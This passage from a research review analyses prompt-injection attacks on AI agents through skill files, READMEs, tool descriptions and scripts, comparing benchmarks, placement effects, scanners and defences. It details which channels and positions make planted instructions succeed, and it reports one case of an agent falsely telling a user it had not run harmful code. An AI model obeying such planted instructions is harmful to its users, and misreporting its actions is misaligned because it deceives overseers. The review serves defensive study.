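| Fetch a web page and follow it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all of the effect comes from the first two rows. Averaged over all seven requests, compliance was about 22 per cent when the request was in documentation and 8 per cent when it was in code or data files. Without the first two requests, it was between 2 and 3 per cent in both. Those two requests, listing files and adding a database query, look like ordinary development work, and a README is a natural place to ask for it. GPT-5.4 never deleted the system file, regardless of where the request appeared. An agent's trust in documentation therefore seems to matter most when the request looks harmless.

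The experiment also can't fully separate the type of file from its location. The README and the TODO file were both in the project's top folder, while every code and data file was in a subfolder. Location is probably not the main cause, because Day and colleagues measured about the same compliance for source files one to three folders deep, though they tested a different model. The user also asked the agent to look through the project first and skim any documentation it came across, which may have contributed by making the documentation seem more authoritative.

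The effect of where an instruction appeared varied by model. Grok-4.6 and GPT-5-mini, like GPT-5.4, obeyed instructions in documentation more than those in code. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom opened either documentation file. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o obeyed 55 to 64 per cent of instructions in web pages and reviews, depending on the kind of harmful request, but 19 to 36 per cent of those in emails. Gemini was more susceptible to instructions in shared documents and calendar entries.

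These patterns are hard to predict. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which placements would succeed, and it did no better overall than a fixed ranking of surfaces by their past success rates. It did worse in the tool-use tasks, where 42 per cent of its first choices succeeded, compared with 53 per cent of the ranking's. A defender who asks a model where agents are vulnerable may therefore get a poor answer.

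Of the instructions that failed in the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.4 ignored about twice as many as it refused, so low compliance in a code file doesn't mean the agent recognised a threat. The model may pay less attention to a sentence in a data file because data files don't usually contain instructions. If so, this lower attention wouldn't protect an agent reading a skill file, where instructions are expected.

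### How the text is delivered

Guo and colleagues also put the coding requests where an agent sees them without opening a file, either at the end of the user's own message or in the description of a tool. With either placement, GPT-5.4 copied the system's account file in every run, compared with 17 per cent of runs when the requests were in the README. It deleted the system file in about two-thirds of runs, compared with none for the README.

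The result for the user's message is unsurprising, since the agent can't tell that someone else wrote the extra sentence. The result for tool descriptions is more relevant to skills, because a skill's description also reaches the model before it starts work, through a channel that normally carries trusted text. GPT-5.4 might therefore obey an instruction hidden in a skill's description more often than one in a README, although this experiment didn't include skills.

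Harnesses also treat instruction files differently from source code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes how Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, into a message right after the system prompt, with a preface telling the model to follow the contents exactly. Codex puts the equivalent file, AGENTS.md, in a user message and labels the text as instructions. Source code reaches the model only as tool output, with no such label.

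Models may obey text less readily when it arrives as tool output than as a message. That could explain part of the gap between either file and a tool description, but not why GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a README more often than those in a data file, because the agent opened both with tools. If models do treat the two differently, a line of SKILL.md would also be more dangerous in Claude Code, which inserts it as a message, than in Codex when the model opens the file itself. An experiment could test this by giving one model the same skill as a message and as tool output.

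### Reading order and length

Guo and colleagues found no clear effect from the order in which an agent reads its files. If text near the end of a file has more influence because it is recent, the last file read might also have more influence than the first. To test this, they had GPT-5.4 do one office task in 1,440 runs, reading its four surfaces in each of the 24 possible orders. Compliance was 6.8 per cent when the agent read the surface containing the instruction first, 3.5 per cent when it read it second, 5.4 per cent third and 4.9 per cent last, and the confidence intervals overlap.

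In the same runs, compliance ranged from 1.4 per cent for Jira to 6.9 per cent for Slack, and the intervals for the two barely overlap. The type of surface therefore probably mattered more than the order, but the comparison covers only one task, and the rates are so low that moderate differences are hard to detect.

Agents were easier to mislead during short tasks. GPT-5.4's compliance was 23.8 per cent in coding tasks with one job, 12.2 per cent in those with two or three, and 10.7 per cent in those with four or five. The groups contain different tasks, so something other than length may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a quick job, such as changing one slide, is low-risk.

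File length had no clear effect. Across 15 files that were originally part of the coding projects, longer files had slightly lower compliance (correlation −0.34), but the trend could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Guo and colleagues infer that length is at most a secondary factor. But 15 files are too few to rule out a moderate effect, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

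A better test keeps the document and the instruction the same and changes only the amount of ordinary text around the instruction. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long inputs, does this by giving a model that reviews scientific papers the abstract, the abstract with two sections of the paper, or the whole paper. Models without a defence, or with only a simple warning in the prompt, were vulnerable at every length. Defences that worked well on the abstract let more attacks through as the text grew longer.

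An agent can look safe on very long inputs only because it fails to finish the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) compared several ways of giving web pages to 13 models. The models followed planted instructions in 3.9 per cent of cases when they received plain text, and in 0.2 per cent when they received the raw response from the web server, which is much longer. But the raw responses often exceeded a model's context window, and the model failed before it produced a usable answer, so the lower rate doesn't show that the models resisted the attack.

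### Skill-Inject

These experiments used project files, web pages and office documents, whereas *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026) tested skills. The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 test cases, each pairing a planted instruction with a user's task. Some of the instructions are harmful in any setting, such as one to delete all of the user's files. Others are harmful only in some contexts, such as one to copy finished documents to a server that may belong to the user's organisation or to a stranger.

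The researchers tested the context-dependent instructions under three conditions. The agent received no security policy, a policy in its standing instructions that authorised the action, or a policy that prohibited it. When the policy authorised the action, carrying it out was correct. They tested GPT models in Codex, Claude models in Claude Code and Gemini models in Gemini CLI. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. A language model judged each run from the agent's final output, its files and a record of its commands.

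Without a policy, agents carried out between 8.6 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 67.6 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent instructions, according to the paper's full table of results. The paper's text instead gives a range of 41 to 79 per cent. Haiku completed fewer of the users' tasks than any other model in the table, so its low rate may partly reflect limited ability. Claude Opus 4.5 is a better example of resistance, since it carried out 26.6 per cent of the instructions and completed 96.1 per cent of the tasks.

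A prohibition lowered the rate for ten of the eleven models, but Gemini 3 Flash still carried out 56.8 per cent of the instructions. When the policy authorised the action, the rate usually rose, as it should, but Opus 4.5's rate fell to 1.4 per cent. The researchers suspect that the attempt to vouch for the instruction made the model more likely to treat it as suspicious.

Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues (2026) later reran 139 of the benchmark's pairs in *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the planted action in 36.0 per cent of them, close to the 32.4 per cent in the original table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron 3 Super, which the benchmark had not covered, attempted it in 52.5 per cent and 12.2 per cent respectively, so the choice of model again made a large difference.

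Unlike Guo and colleagues' study, Skill-Inject counts every run, whether or not the agent read the planted line. If some agents in Codex stopped reading before that line, they obeyed it more often when they did read it than their success rates suggest.

#### The description and the body

Schmotz and colleagues also tested whether an attacker gains anything from controlling the skill's description. They compared runs with a planted instruction only in the body to runs with one in the description as well. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate rose from 46.8 to 64.5 per cent without a policy, and from 26.1 to 43.7 per cent when the policy prohibited the action. It rose less when the policy authorised the action, from 43.1 to 50.1 per cent. The average increase across the three conditions was 14.1 percentage points in the paper's table, although its text gives 10.6.

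This experiment shows that putting the instruction in the description as well as the body helps an attacker, but no condition used the description alone, so it can't show which place is more dangerous. The increase has at least three possible causes. The agent may have given more weight to text in the system prompt, two mentions may have been more persuasive than one, or the description may have reached agents that didn't read the relevant part of the body. A test with the instruction only in the description would help separate these causes, especially if it recorded what each agent had read. The 2025 demonstration with the PowerPoint skill found no difference between the two places, but it was too small to rule one out.

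#### Longer skills had higher rates, but not because of length alone

The benchmark compares the five shortest skills with the five longest. The table gives the highest reported attack success rate for each.

| Skill | Length in characters | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| code-review | 5,746 | 0.0% |
| write-unit-tests | 9,023 | 0.0% |
| python-code | 9,274 | 19.3% |
| shellcheck-configuration | 9,511 | 0.0% |
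| database-migration | 10,747 | 0.0% |
| hf-paper-publisher | 87,154 | 0.0% |
| mcp | 146,531 | 25.6% |
| hf-llm-trainer | 154,861 | 3.8% |
| docx | 198,099 | 45.0% |
| pptx | 253,002 | 45.4% |

The two longest skills had the highest attack success rates, and no attack succeeded on four of the five shortest. But the table doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content. Schmotz and colleagues point out that they paired different skills with different numbers and types of instructions, so a skill's rate also depends on which ones they tried. The two skills at the bottom of the table both edit office documents, which may have made the planted instructions seem more relevant. The hf-paper-publisher skill is much longer than any of the short ones, and no attack on it succeeded.

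The lengths in the table are also a poor guide to how much text the agents read. The recommended maximum for a skill's body is around 20,000 characters, and the figure for the PowerPoint skill is more than twelve times that. The skill's main file is much shorter than this figure, so the count almost certainly includes supporting files and perhaps scripts. The table probably compares the sizes of whole folders, much of which an agent may never open.

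Context limits also complicate the comparison. GPT-4, the oldest model in the benchmark, had the lowest attack success rate but also completed the fewest tasks. Many of the skills were too long for its context window, so it missed legitimate instructions as well as planted ones. Part of its apparent resistance therefore came from not taking in the text, as with the raw web pages.

Fujinuma and colleagues tested a second model that filtered skills before the agent received them. Skills with little documentation were the hardest for it to clean, because the planted text made up a larger share of the content and was harder to isolate. By contrast, *LongPIBench* found that most detectors that check a document piece by piece missed more attacks when the pieces were larger, though they also raised fewer false alarms. Whether length helps or hinders a defence may therefore depend on how the defence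 handles the text.

### Why the position results disagree

Other studies differ on whether the effect is strongest at the start, in the middle or at the end. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured how often agents that store information from documents for later use also stored planted texts. Of the planted texts meant to change the model's behaviour, Kimi-K2.6 stored 58 per cent of those in the middle of a document and 53 per cent of those towards the end, but only 3 per cent of those after the last line. GPT-5.5 stored 8, 7 and 4 per cent respectively.

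That seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, who found the end most effective, but one study measured whether agents stored a text and the other whether they acted on it. The agents in *Hidden in Memory* also had a defence that marks outside text as data, which may affect a sentence after the end of a document differently from one inside it. "The end" can also mean different places. Kimi-K2.6 treated an instruction three-quarters of the way through a document much more like one in the middle than like one added after the last line.

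"Early" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the agent's task or to the text the agent reads. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often when the agent could encounter the instruction at an early step of its task. Within a single tool response, however, they succeeded more often when the instruction was in a later field. These results are compatible because an instruction can come early in the task and late in the response.

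Instructions planted at early steps may succeed more often partly because agents are more likely to read them. An agent that finishes its task quickly never reads text planted at later steps. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) plants instructions at different steps in 20 scenarios and divides the number of successes at each step by all 20. If the agent never makes the tool call that would deliver the instruction, the scenario counts as a failed attack. The success rate could therefore fall at later steps even if agents obeyed every instruction they read. Guo and colleagues excluded unread instructions, which may be why they found no clear effect of reading order.

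Results for skill files are also hard to interpret. *SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions were more effective early in SKILL.md, but its comparison changed both the instruction's position and how it was presented. Presentation can matter a great deal, since changing the format reversed the effect of position in the README tests by Day and colleagues.

Skill-Inject also varied where the harmful instruction appeared in the skill file. The researchers tried each of 36 instructions at five different lines and counted an instruction as successful if it worked at least once. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 18.3 per cent of single runs and 38.9 per cent of cases by this count, and the researchers conclude that position was the main source of variation. But the rise could come from the extra attempts alone. If each attempt had an independent 18.3 per cent chance of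 success, at least one of five would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. The single runs also used a larger set of instructions and a different judge. Running each instruction five times at the same line would help separate the effect of position from that of repeated attempts, and success rates for each line would show which positions are riskier.

Differences between models also explain some of the disagreement. Position changed the results by up to 55 percentage points for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 12 for GPT-4o, but by no more than about 4 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Position can make little difference when a model seldom obeys hidden instructions, so the large effects come from models that were already easy to mislead.

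Advice on where to put ordinary instructions also conflicts. Anthropic tells skill authors to put important instructions near the top so that they survive compaction, but recommends putting instructions at the end of long prompts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that no one had tested such advice on configuration files by varying one feature at a time.

What the instruction asks for may matter more than its position. In the June version of *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) argued that agents' suspicion of out-of-place commands matters more than read coverage, though they have since rewritten the paper. The coding results for GPT-5.4 are consistent with this. Its compliance with instructions in the README ranged from 86 per cent to zero depending on the request, while moving an instruction within a file changed the average by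 less than 2 points. But suspicion can't be the deciding factor when the agent hardly ever reads the instruction.

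## When reading more protects an agent and when it exposes it

An agent that reads more of a skill is more likely to encounter a hidden instruction, but also more likely to encounter text showing that the instruction doesn't belong there. The first effect is a reason for agents to read as little of a skill as possible and the second is a reason to read all of it, though neither reason holds in every case.

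### The argument for reading less

The argument that reading less is safer has three premises:

1. A hidden instruction can steer an agent only if the agent reads it.
2. An agent that reads fewer lines will read fewer hidden instructions.
3. Leaving the other lines unread does no harm.

There is good evidence that unread text can't steer an agent. Lia and Roy Dipta found that agents almost never took a planted action when the instruction for it hadn't reached them. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that applies this idea to an agent that sorts bug reports from web pages anyone can edit. A program gives the page to a second model, which has no access to the project's files or the network, and asks whether the report describes a certain kind of fault. The program passes only "yes", "no" or "unclear" to the agent, which never sees the page. An instruction on the page can change which of these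 words the agent receives, but the instruction itself can't reach the agent.

This works for a question with a few possible answers. But an agent that uses a skill needs detailed instructions, so it has to receive much more than one word.

An agent that reads fewer lines can still read just as many hidden instructions, because the harness loads some text whatever the agent chooses to open. Skill names and descriptions load at startup, and Claude Code loads the whole body of any skill the agent uses. Opening fewer supporting files doesn't make the agent less likely to read an instruction hidden in any of this text.

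A script can do harm when the agent runs it, even if the agent hasn't read the source, so the premise that unread text is harmless is the weakest one. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that the transcript may then contain only a single command, with no record of the files the script read or deleted or the servers it contacted.

Unread text can also contain a warning. Suppose SKILL.md tells the agent to copy finished reports to a certain server, and a supporting file lists every server the skill's author uses. If that server isn't on the list, only an agent that reads both files can spot the discrepancy.

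Models that read less aren't reliably safer. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on finance, consulting and legal work in simulated offices with 115 to 328 files per task. In one set of 30 runs per model, the researchers planted an instruction to run a harmful script. Claude Opus 5 read the instruction in 90 per cent of its runs, but the attack succeeded in only 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna read it in 37 per cent, and the attack succeeded in 30 per cent. Opus 5 ran at the maximum reasoning effort and Luna at a low one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading.

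### The argument for reading everything

The opposite argument needs four premises:

1. The skill or the user's request contains evidence that the hidden instruction doesn't belong.
2. An agent that reads everything will read this evidence before it acts.
3. The agent will recognise that the instruction is suspect.
4. An agent that recognises this will refuse.

An agent that reads everything also reads every hidden instruction, including those in files the task doesn't require. If it finds no evidence that an instruction is malicious, or finds it but doesn't act on it, the extra reading has only made the attack possible.

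Li and colleagues point out that the skill format doesn't require a skill to state which resources it needs. An agent may well read an entire skill without finding a list of permitted servers to check an instruction against.

Agents also often fail to recognise a harmful instruction they have read. Yang et al. gave two coding agents 2,826 test skills, each containing a harmful command. Gemini CLI tried to run the command in about 96 per cent of its runs and Qwen Code in 72 to 74 per cent. Gemini CLI must have read nearly all of the commands, since it couldn't follow them otherwise. Across 5,629 runs, the agents explicitly refused on safety grounds in only 2 per cent. In most of the other failed attacks, the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without running it.

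Whether an instruction looks suspicious can depend on facts outside the text. In one part of *APEX-Harm*, DeepSeek V4 Flash read all 30 planted instructions. It carried out only 1 of the 14 that had effects outside the organisation, such as emailing a file to a stranger, but 15 of the 16 that put information in a shared folder or calendar where an unauthorised colleague could see it. In one of these runs, its reasoning described writing to the shared folder as harmless because nothing was leaving the organisation. Reading more of the instruction wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed to consider who could open the folder.

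An agent may recognise a risk and go ahead anyway. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) calls this "recognition but no reaction" and treats it as a separate type of failure.

Even an explicit warning has a limited effect. When Fujinuma and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its system prompt exactly which planted action to avoid, the attack success rate fell only from 36 to 23 per cent.

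The same agent can also respond differently to the same text. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed test runs up to the point where an agent first read a planted instruction, then let the agent continue several times from that point. From 7 per cent of these starting points, the small model Qwen3-8B obeyed in some continuations and resisted in others when its reasoning mode was off. With reasoning on, that share rose to 28 per cent. Reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so letting a model reason about what it has read doesn't always make it safer.

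### A small model of the trade-off

A simple formula combines the two arguments. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Let:

- *a* be the probability that the agent reads the hidden instruction
- *b* be the probability that an agent that has read the instruction also reads the evidence against it before acting
- *p* be the probability that it obeys without the evidence
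- *q* be the probability that it obeys with the evidence

The probability of harm is then:

harm = *a*[(1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*]

This is reach times compliance, with separate compliance rates for runs with and without the evidence. Suppose the agent obeys 70 per cent of the time without the evidence (*p* = 0.7) and 10 per cent of the time with it (*q* = 0.1). The table shows three ways of reading the skill.

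| How the agent reads | *a* | *b* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads little | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Reads more, and often finds the evidence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Reads more, but seldom finds the evidence | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

In the last two rows, the agent is equally likely to read the instruction, but the additional reading lowers the probability of harm in one row and raises it in the other. The break-even value of *b* is about 0.46. If the agent finds the evidence less often than that, it would have been safer reading little.

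The location of the instruction can determine whether reading more helps. If it is in the body of a skill that Claude Code loads in full, *a* is already 1, so in this model reading the supporting files can only help. Raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.6 would then lower harm from 0.64 to 0.34. If the instruction is instead in a supporting file that the task doesn't require, an agent that doesn't open the file faces no risk from it, while an agent that reads everything would face a 10 per cent risk even if it always found the evidence.

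The outcome also depends on how much the evidence reduces the agent's obedience. In the table, the reduction is 86 per cent. The extra reading in the second row lowers harm only if the reduction is greater than about 63 per cent. A warning that Fujinuma and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 cut the success rate of attacks on it by 36 per cent. If evidence within a skill had the same effect, the extra reading would raise harm by about a fifth. A policy that Day and colleagues put in AGENTS.md cut the rate for gpt-oss-120b by 60 per cent, which would leave harm almost unchanged. Both were warnings in the agent's standing instructions, so they are only rough substitutes for evidence that an agent finds for itself.

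The model leaves out other effects of reading more. It assumes that the extra ordinary text doesn't change *p* or *q*, and that the new lines contain no other hidden instructions. It also treats the reader and the actor as the same agent, though they need not be.

Fujinuma and colleagues used a second model to clean skills. It cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 36 per cent to 12.9 per cent when it filtered the text during the task, and to 7.2 per cent when it rewrote the skills in advance. With filtering during the task, attacks succeeded in 11.5 per cent of sessions where the agent and the second model had a single exchange, but in only 3 per cent of those with three or more. Requests for a skill's complete documentation at once were the riskiest, but this is only a correlation, since agents may make such requests more often for certain skills or tasks.

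### Reading a script before running it

The trade-off is simpler for a harmful script, because the script can do harm even if the agent never reads its source. If the agent inspects the script with probability *b*, and runs it with probability *p* without inspection and *q* after inspection, the probability of harm is (1 − *b*)*p* + *bq*. Inspection lowers this probability whenever *q* is less than *p*. The main exception is a source file that also contains written instructions to the agent, because inspecting the file would bring those instructions into the agent's context.

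*APEX-Harm* provides indirect evidence that inspection helps. In one category of test, the user asked the agent to run a script that, unknown to the user, came from an attacker. Some scripts were readable source code, and others were compiled, which an agent can run but can't easily read. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | Readable source (5 runs) | Compiled (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
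| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 100% |

The average success rate was 36 per cent for readable scripts and 72 per cent for compiled ones. Readable scripts also had the lowest success rate, or tied for it, with every model in the other two categories that Yang and colleagues compared this way. The researchers attribute this to agents reading the source and then refusing to run it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 read a supposed calculator script, saw that it would forward an email containing a one-time password, and did the calculation from the spreadsheet instead.

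Each model had only five runs, however, so a single run changes a result by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Terra's 80 per cent may be too low, since attacks of this kind succeeded in all 30 of its runs in the main experiment. A file's format can also affect how suspicious it looks. Claude Opus 5, for example, checked one type of compiled file more thoroughly than usual before running it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the agent's ability to read the code.

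Inspection can protect the user only if the agent waits for the result. In another run, Claude Opus 5 sent the requests to run a script and to analyze its code in the same step. By the time it warned that the code was malicious, the script had already downloaded and run another program. Claude Sonnet 5 once ran a script near the start of its work and read the source 15 messages later. It then told the user that it hadn't run the email-forwarding code, but the mailbox showed that the script had forwarded a message. GPT-6 Astra tried to read a compiled script, received an error, and ran it anyway.

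An agent that reads a script's output but not its source can miss what the script does. Claude Opus 5 ran one script without inspecting it and concluded from the output that it did nothing, but the script had posted an unauthorised chat message.

Comparisons between attacks show a similar pattern. The October 2026 version of *One Skill, Two Masters* by Hao and colleagues reports results for several attack methods against Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. The agent inspected one method's code in only 5.6 per cent of trials, and that method caused harm in 71.8 per cent of cases. Two other methods, whose code the agent inspected in about half of trials, caused harm in 44.7 and 12.9 per cent of cases.

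This doesn't prove that inspection caused the difference. The two methods with similar inspection rates had very different rates of harm, so something else must matter too. The three methods differ in other ways besides how often the agent inspected their code, and the agent sometimes avoided harm by not using the script, without having read any code. An agent that already distrusts a script may also be both more likely to inspect it and less likely to run it. The two percentages also count different things, since a case counted as harmful if either of two trials caused harm, while the inspection rate is per trial.

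A stronger test would measure whether harm falls when agents are made to inspect scripts. Jia and colleagues came close in *SkillJect*. When they told GLM-4.7 to read every script before running it and to refuse harmful ones, the attack success rate fell from 97.3 to 48.3 per cent. But the instruction to refuse also warned the agent that scripts might be dangerous, so the agent might have become more cautious even if it had read no more than before.

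No published study appears to control whether an agent inspects a script while keeping everything else the same. A researcher could do this by showing the agent the script's source in half the runs and withholding it in the other half, with the same task and no advice about whether to run the script.

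## What read coverage implies for defences

An agent that uses a skill, a person who approves it and an automatic scanner that checks it for malicious content rarely read the same text. Suppose a skill consists of a 200-line SKILL.md, a 300-line guide and a 100-line script. The person and the scanner check only SKILL.md. The agent reads SKILL.md and the first 100 lines of the guide, then runs the script without opening it. The agent has read or run 400 lines, but the person and the scanner checked only 200 of them.

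A hidden instruction is most dangerous in those 200 lines, because one in the rest of the guide can't affect this run and one in SKILL.md has had two chances of being caught. A second scanner that also checks only SKILL.md would leave all 200 lines unchecked, while one that checks the script would halve that number.

### What the person sees

Even someone who opens SKILL.md may not see all of it. It is a Markdown file, which websites and editors turn into a formatted page. That page leaves out comments, but the model usually receives the raw file, comments included.

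In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether such comments can mislead a model. They gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air a skill and asked them to format some code. With a clean skill, both models asked for the code or its location. When a comment in the skill told them to collect passwords and other private data, both proposed using tools that would help them do it.

The researchers then added a two-part defence. They prompted the models to treat skills as untrusted, leave sensitive data alone unless the user had authorised access, and report hidden instructions. They also had the software that carries out tool calls block access to sensitive files and settings. Both models stopped proposing the harmful calls and said they would ignore the suspicious text.

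The test was small, with one task, a yes-or-no result for each model and no reported repeat runs. An attack also counted as successful if the output merely named one of three tools. Blocking a tool call doesn't stop a model from proposing it, so the prompt probably produced the whole improvement. The result therefore doesn't show whether the blocks work. Wang and colleagues also recommend the simpler remedy of showing reviewers everything the model receives or removing hidden text before it reaches the model.

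Visible text can also omit what a reviewer needs to know. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, searched 878 cybersecurity skills for wording that would tell a reader what the skill needs, what it produces and what its limits are, and for an example. Only 2.3 per cent had all four. Wen also examined six skills more closely and found that five left out details, such as the command to run, that appeared only in the code. The study didn't test users, so it doesn't show what they understand.

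### False alarms and missed attacks

Scanners also flag many harmless skills. In one June 2026 test, four language-model judges falsely flagged an average of 74.6 per cent of clean skills. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) found that Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones (55 per cent). With a small language model added, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones.

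Because malicious skills are rare, nearly all of these alarms would be false in practice. The higher of the two survey estimates given earlier is that 0.41 per cent of published skills are malicious, or 41 in 10,000. At the rates in this test, the scanner would catch about 37 of those 41 and flag nearly 5,500 harmless skills, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Someone checking that many alarms may soon start to dismiss them.

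Many false alarms come from behaviour that a skill needs. In the research library that Kassis and colleagues describe, a scanner repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access key and contacting their own online service. The maintainers can't ignore such warnings, though, because a similar rule had found a real problem, which they fixed.

Different scanners also flag different skills. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills and found only 33 that all five flagged. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and traced much of their disagreement to their examining different parts of a skill. Most of the evidence against malicious skills was in their code, which a scanner that looks for risky instructions largely didn't cover. A clean result from one scanner is therefore little evidence that the parts it doesn't check are safe.

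RouteGuard, a detector by Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), examines how a model's internal activity changes when it processes SKILL.md. This requires access to the model's internals, and it does not check scripts. On skills from Skill-Inject, 80 per cent of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 42 per cent of the tampered skills. Seven other detectors caught between none and 24 per cent. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.75 for RouteGuard on the same skills, but the 80 and 42 per cent figures, which F1 combines, imply a score of only 0.55.

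### The quantity each defence changes

Reach and compliance determine how often an agent tries to carry out a hidden instruction. Some defences work after that point, by making the attempt fail. If compliance counts every attempt, the harm from a written instruction is:

harm rate = reach (R) × compliance (C) × share of attempts that do harm (H)

A harmful script can run without the agent reading it, so a defence that acts only on R may have no effect on it. The table compares the main options.

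| Defence | What it changes | Does it help with unread scripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter skills | R, in either direction | Only if the author removes scripts |
| Full read before acting | Raises R; may lower C | Only if it includes the source code |
| Inspection before running a script | The chance that the agent runs harmful code | Yes, if the agent can read the code |
| Coverage logs | Nothing directly | They show which scripts the agent left unread |
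| Security rules that are always loaded | C | Only if a rule makes the agent avoid or inspect them |
| Review and version pinning | R, by keeping tampered skills out | Yes, if the review covers scripts |
| Limits on files, network and commands | H | Yes |

### Shorter skills and full reads

A shorter skill helps mainly because a person can review all of it. It doesn't reliably make an agent less likely to read a hidden instruction, since an agent that prints the first 220 lines of a file will read all of a 150-line skill. Moving text from SKILL.md to supporting files leaves reviewers with the same amount to check, and may put that text where they are less likely to look.

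No published experiment appears to have shortened a skill while keeping a hidden instruction the same. When Fujinuma and colleagues had a model rewrite skills to remove planted instructions, it also merged all 150 supporting text files into the main files. The main files nearly doubled in length on average, though the PowerPoint skill lost about half its content. Merging files gives a reviewer fewer places to check. But the attack rate fell at least partly because the model had removed planted text, so the result doesn't show whether merging the files helped.

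In the harm model, requiring the agent to read the whole folder before acting helps only if the agent finds evidence against a hidden instruction often enough and acts on it. Reading the whole folder also uses more tokens, and the largest skills may not fit in the context window.

It is safer to have a second model, which can't act on the user's files, read the full document. The agent then receives only what this model passes on, so hidden instructions are less likely to reach it. In tests by Fujinuma and colleagues, such a filter cut the attack success rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 52.5 to 2.9 per cent. But the filter adds a delay, and it wasn't given the user's task, so it couldn't judge whether an instruction suited that task.

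### Inspection before running a script

A harness could block a script from running until its full source had entered the agent's context at an earlier step. This would prevent the mistake in which Claude Opus 5 asked to run a script and analyse it at the same time. The agent would still have to recognise harmful code and decide not to run it.

No published test appears to have measured this kind of rule. The closest evidence is the *SkillJect* test, in which an instruction to read scripts and refuse harmful ones roughly halved the attack success rate. The rule uses extra tokens, but its main drawback is that it exposes the agent to any instructions written in the source. It also needs an exception for compiled programs, which the harness would have to block or isolate.

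### Coverage logs

A log of what the agent read can show reviewers where to look, though it doesn't stop an attack. Comparing the log with a record of the reviewed files identifies the lines that the agent read or ran but nobody checked. In the example at the start of this section, these would be the first 100 lines of the guide and the whole script. If someone later finds a malicious line, the log also shows which earlier runs were exposed to it.

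Ordinary activity logs may not contain this information. Li and colleagues describe a test in which a skill sent out a project's entire source code in four interactions with the user and left the audit log empty. They argue that recording actions isn't enough without a description of which files and servers the skill should use.

Similarly, a coverage log records the text that entered the context but not the files a script read, so it should be kept alongside a record of file access and network connections. The log may also contain private documents, so storing it creates a security risk.

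### Security rules that are always loaded

A security rule can make an agent less likely to follow a hidden instruction only if the rule is in the context when the agent reads that instruction. *SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises against putting such rules in a skill that the agent loads on demand. A malicious request could influence the model before it loads the rules, or lead it not to load them.

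*SkillShield* instead puts up to 10,000 characters of rules, or about 2,400 tokens, in the system prompt. In tests on six models, rules covering every category of harmful request in a benchmark lowered the attack success rate from 67.4 to 43.6 per cent. Rules that used all of the space for the category being tested lowered it to 14.5 per cent. More specific rules therefore work better, but a defender seldom knows which kind of attack to expect.

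The harmful requests came from the user, so these results are only indirect evidence about tampered skills. The rules also take up space in every request to the model. They caused few unnecessary refusals, an average of 0.14 per cent on 731 ordinary programming tasks, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether agents could still complete those tasks.

In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested rules as a defence against tampered skills and related files. They gave Codex a security skill and added standing instructions to AGENTS.md. Attacks succeeded in 18 of 60 cases, down from 25, but the agent completed only 15 of the users' tasks, down from 20. With so few cases, either change could be due to chance.

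The table lists this result alongside others for tampered skills. The two studies used different cases, so rates can be compared within a row but not between studies.

| Study and defence | Agent | Attack success, without | Attack success, with | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin: security skill and AGENTS.md | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 42% | 30% | 33% | 25% |
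| Jin: checks on tool calls | Claude Code, GLM-5.1 | 32% | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| Fujinuma: 48 rules in the system prompt | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 26.6% | 80% | 81% |
| Fujinuma: filtering during the task | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 12.9% | 80% | 83% |
| Fujinuma: rewriting in advance | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 7.2% | 80% | 87% |
| Fujinuma: filtering during the task | OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 2.9% | 88% | 84% |
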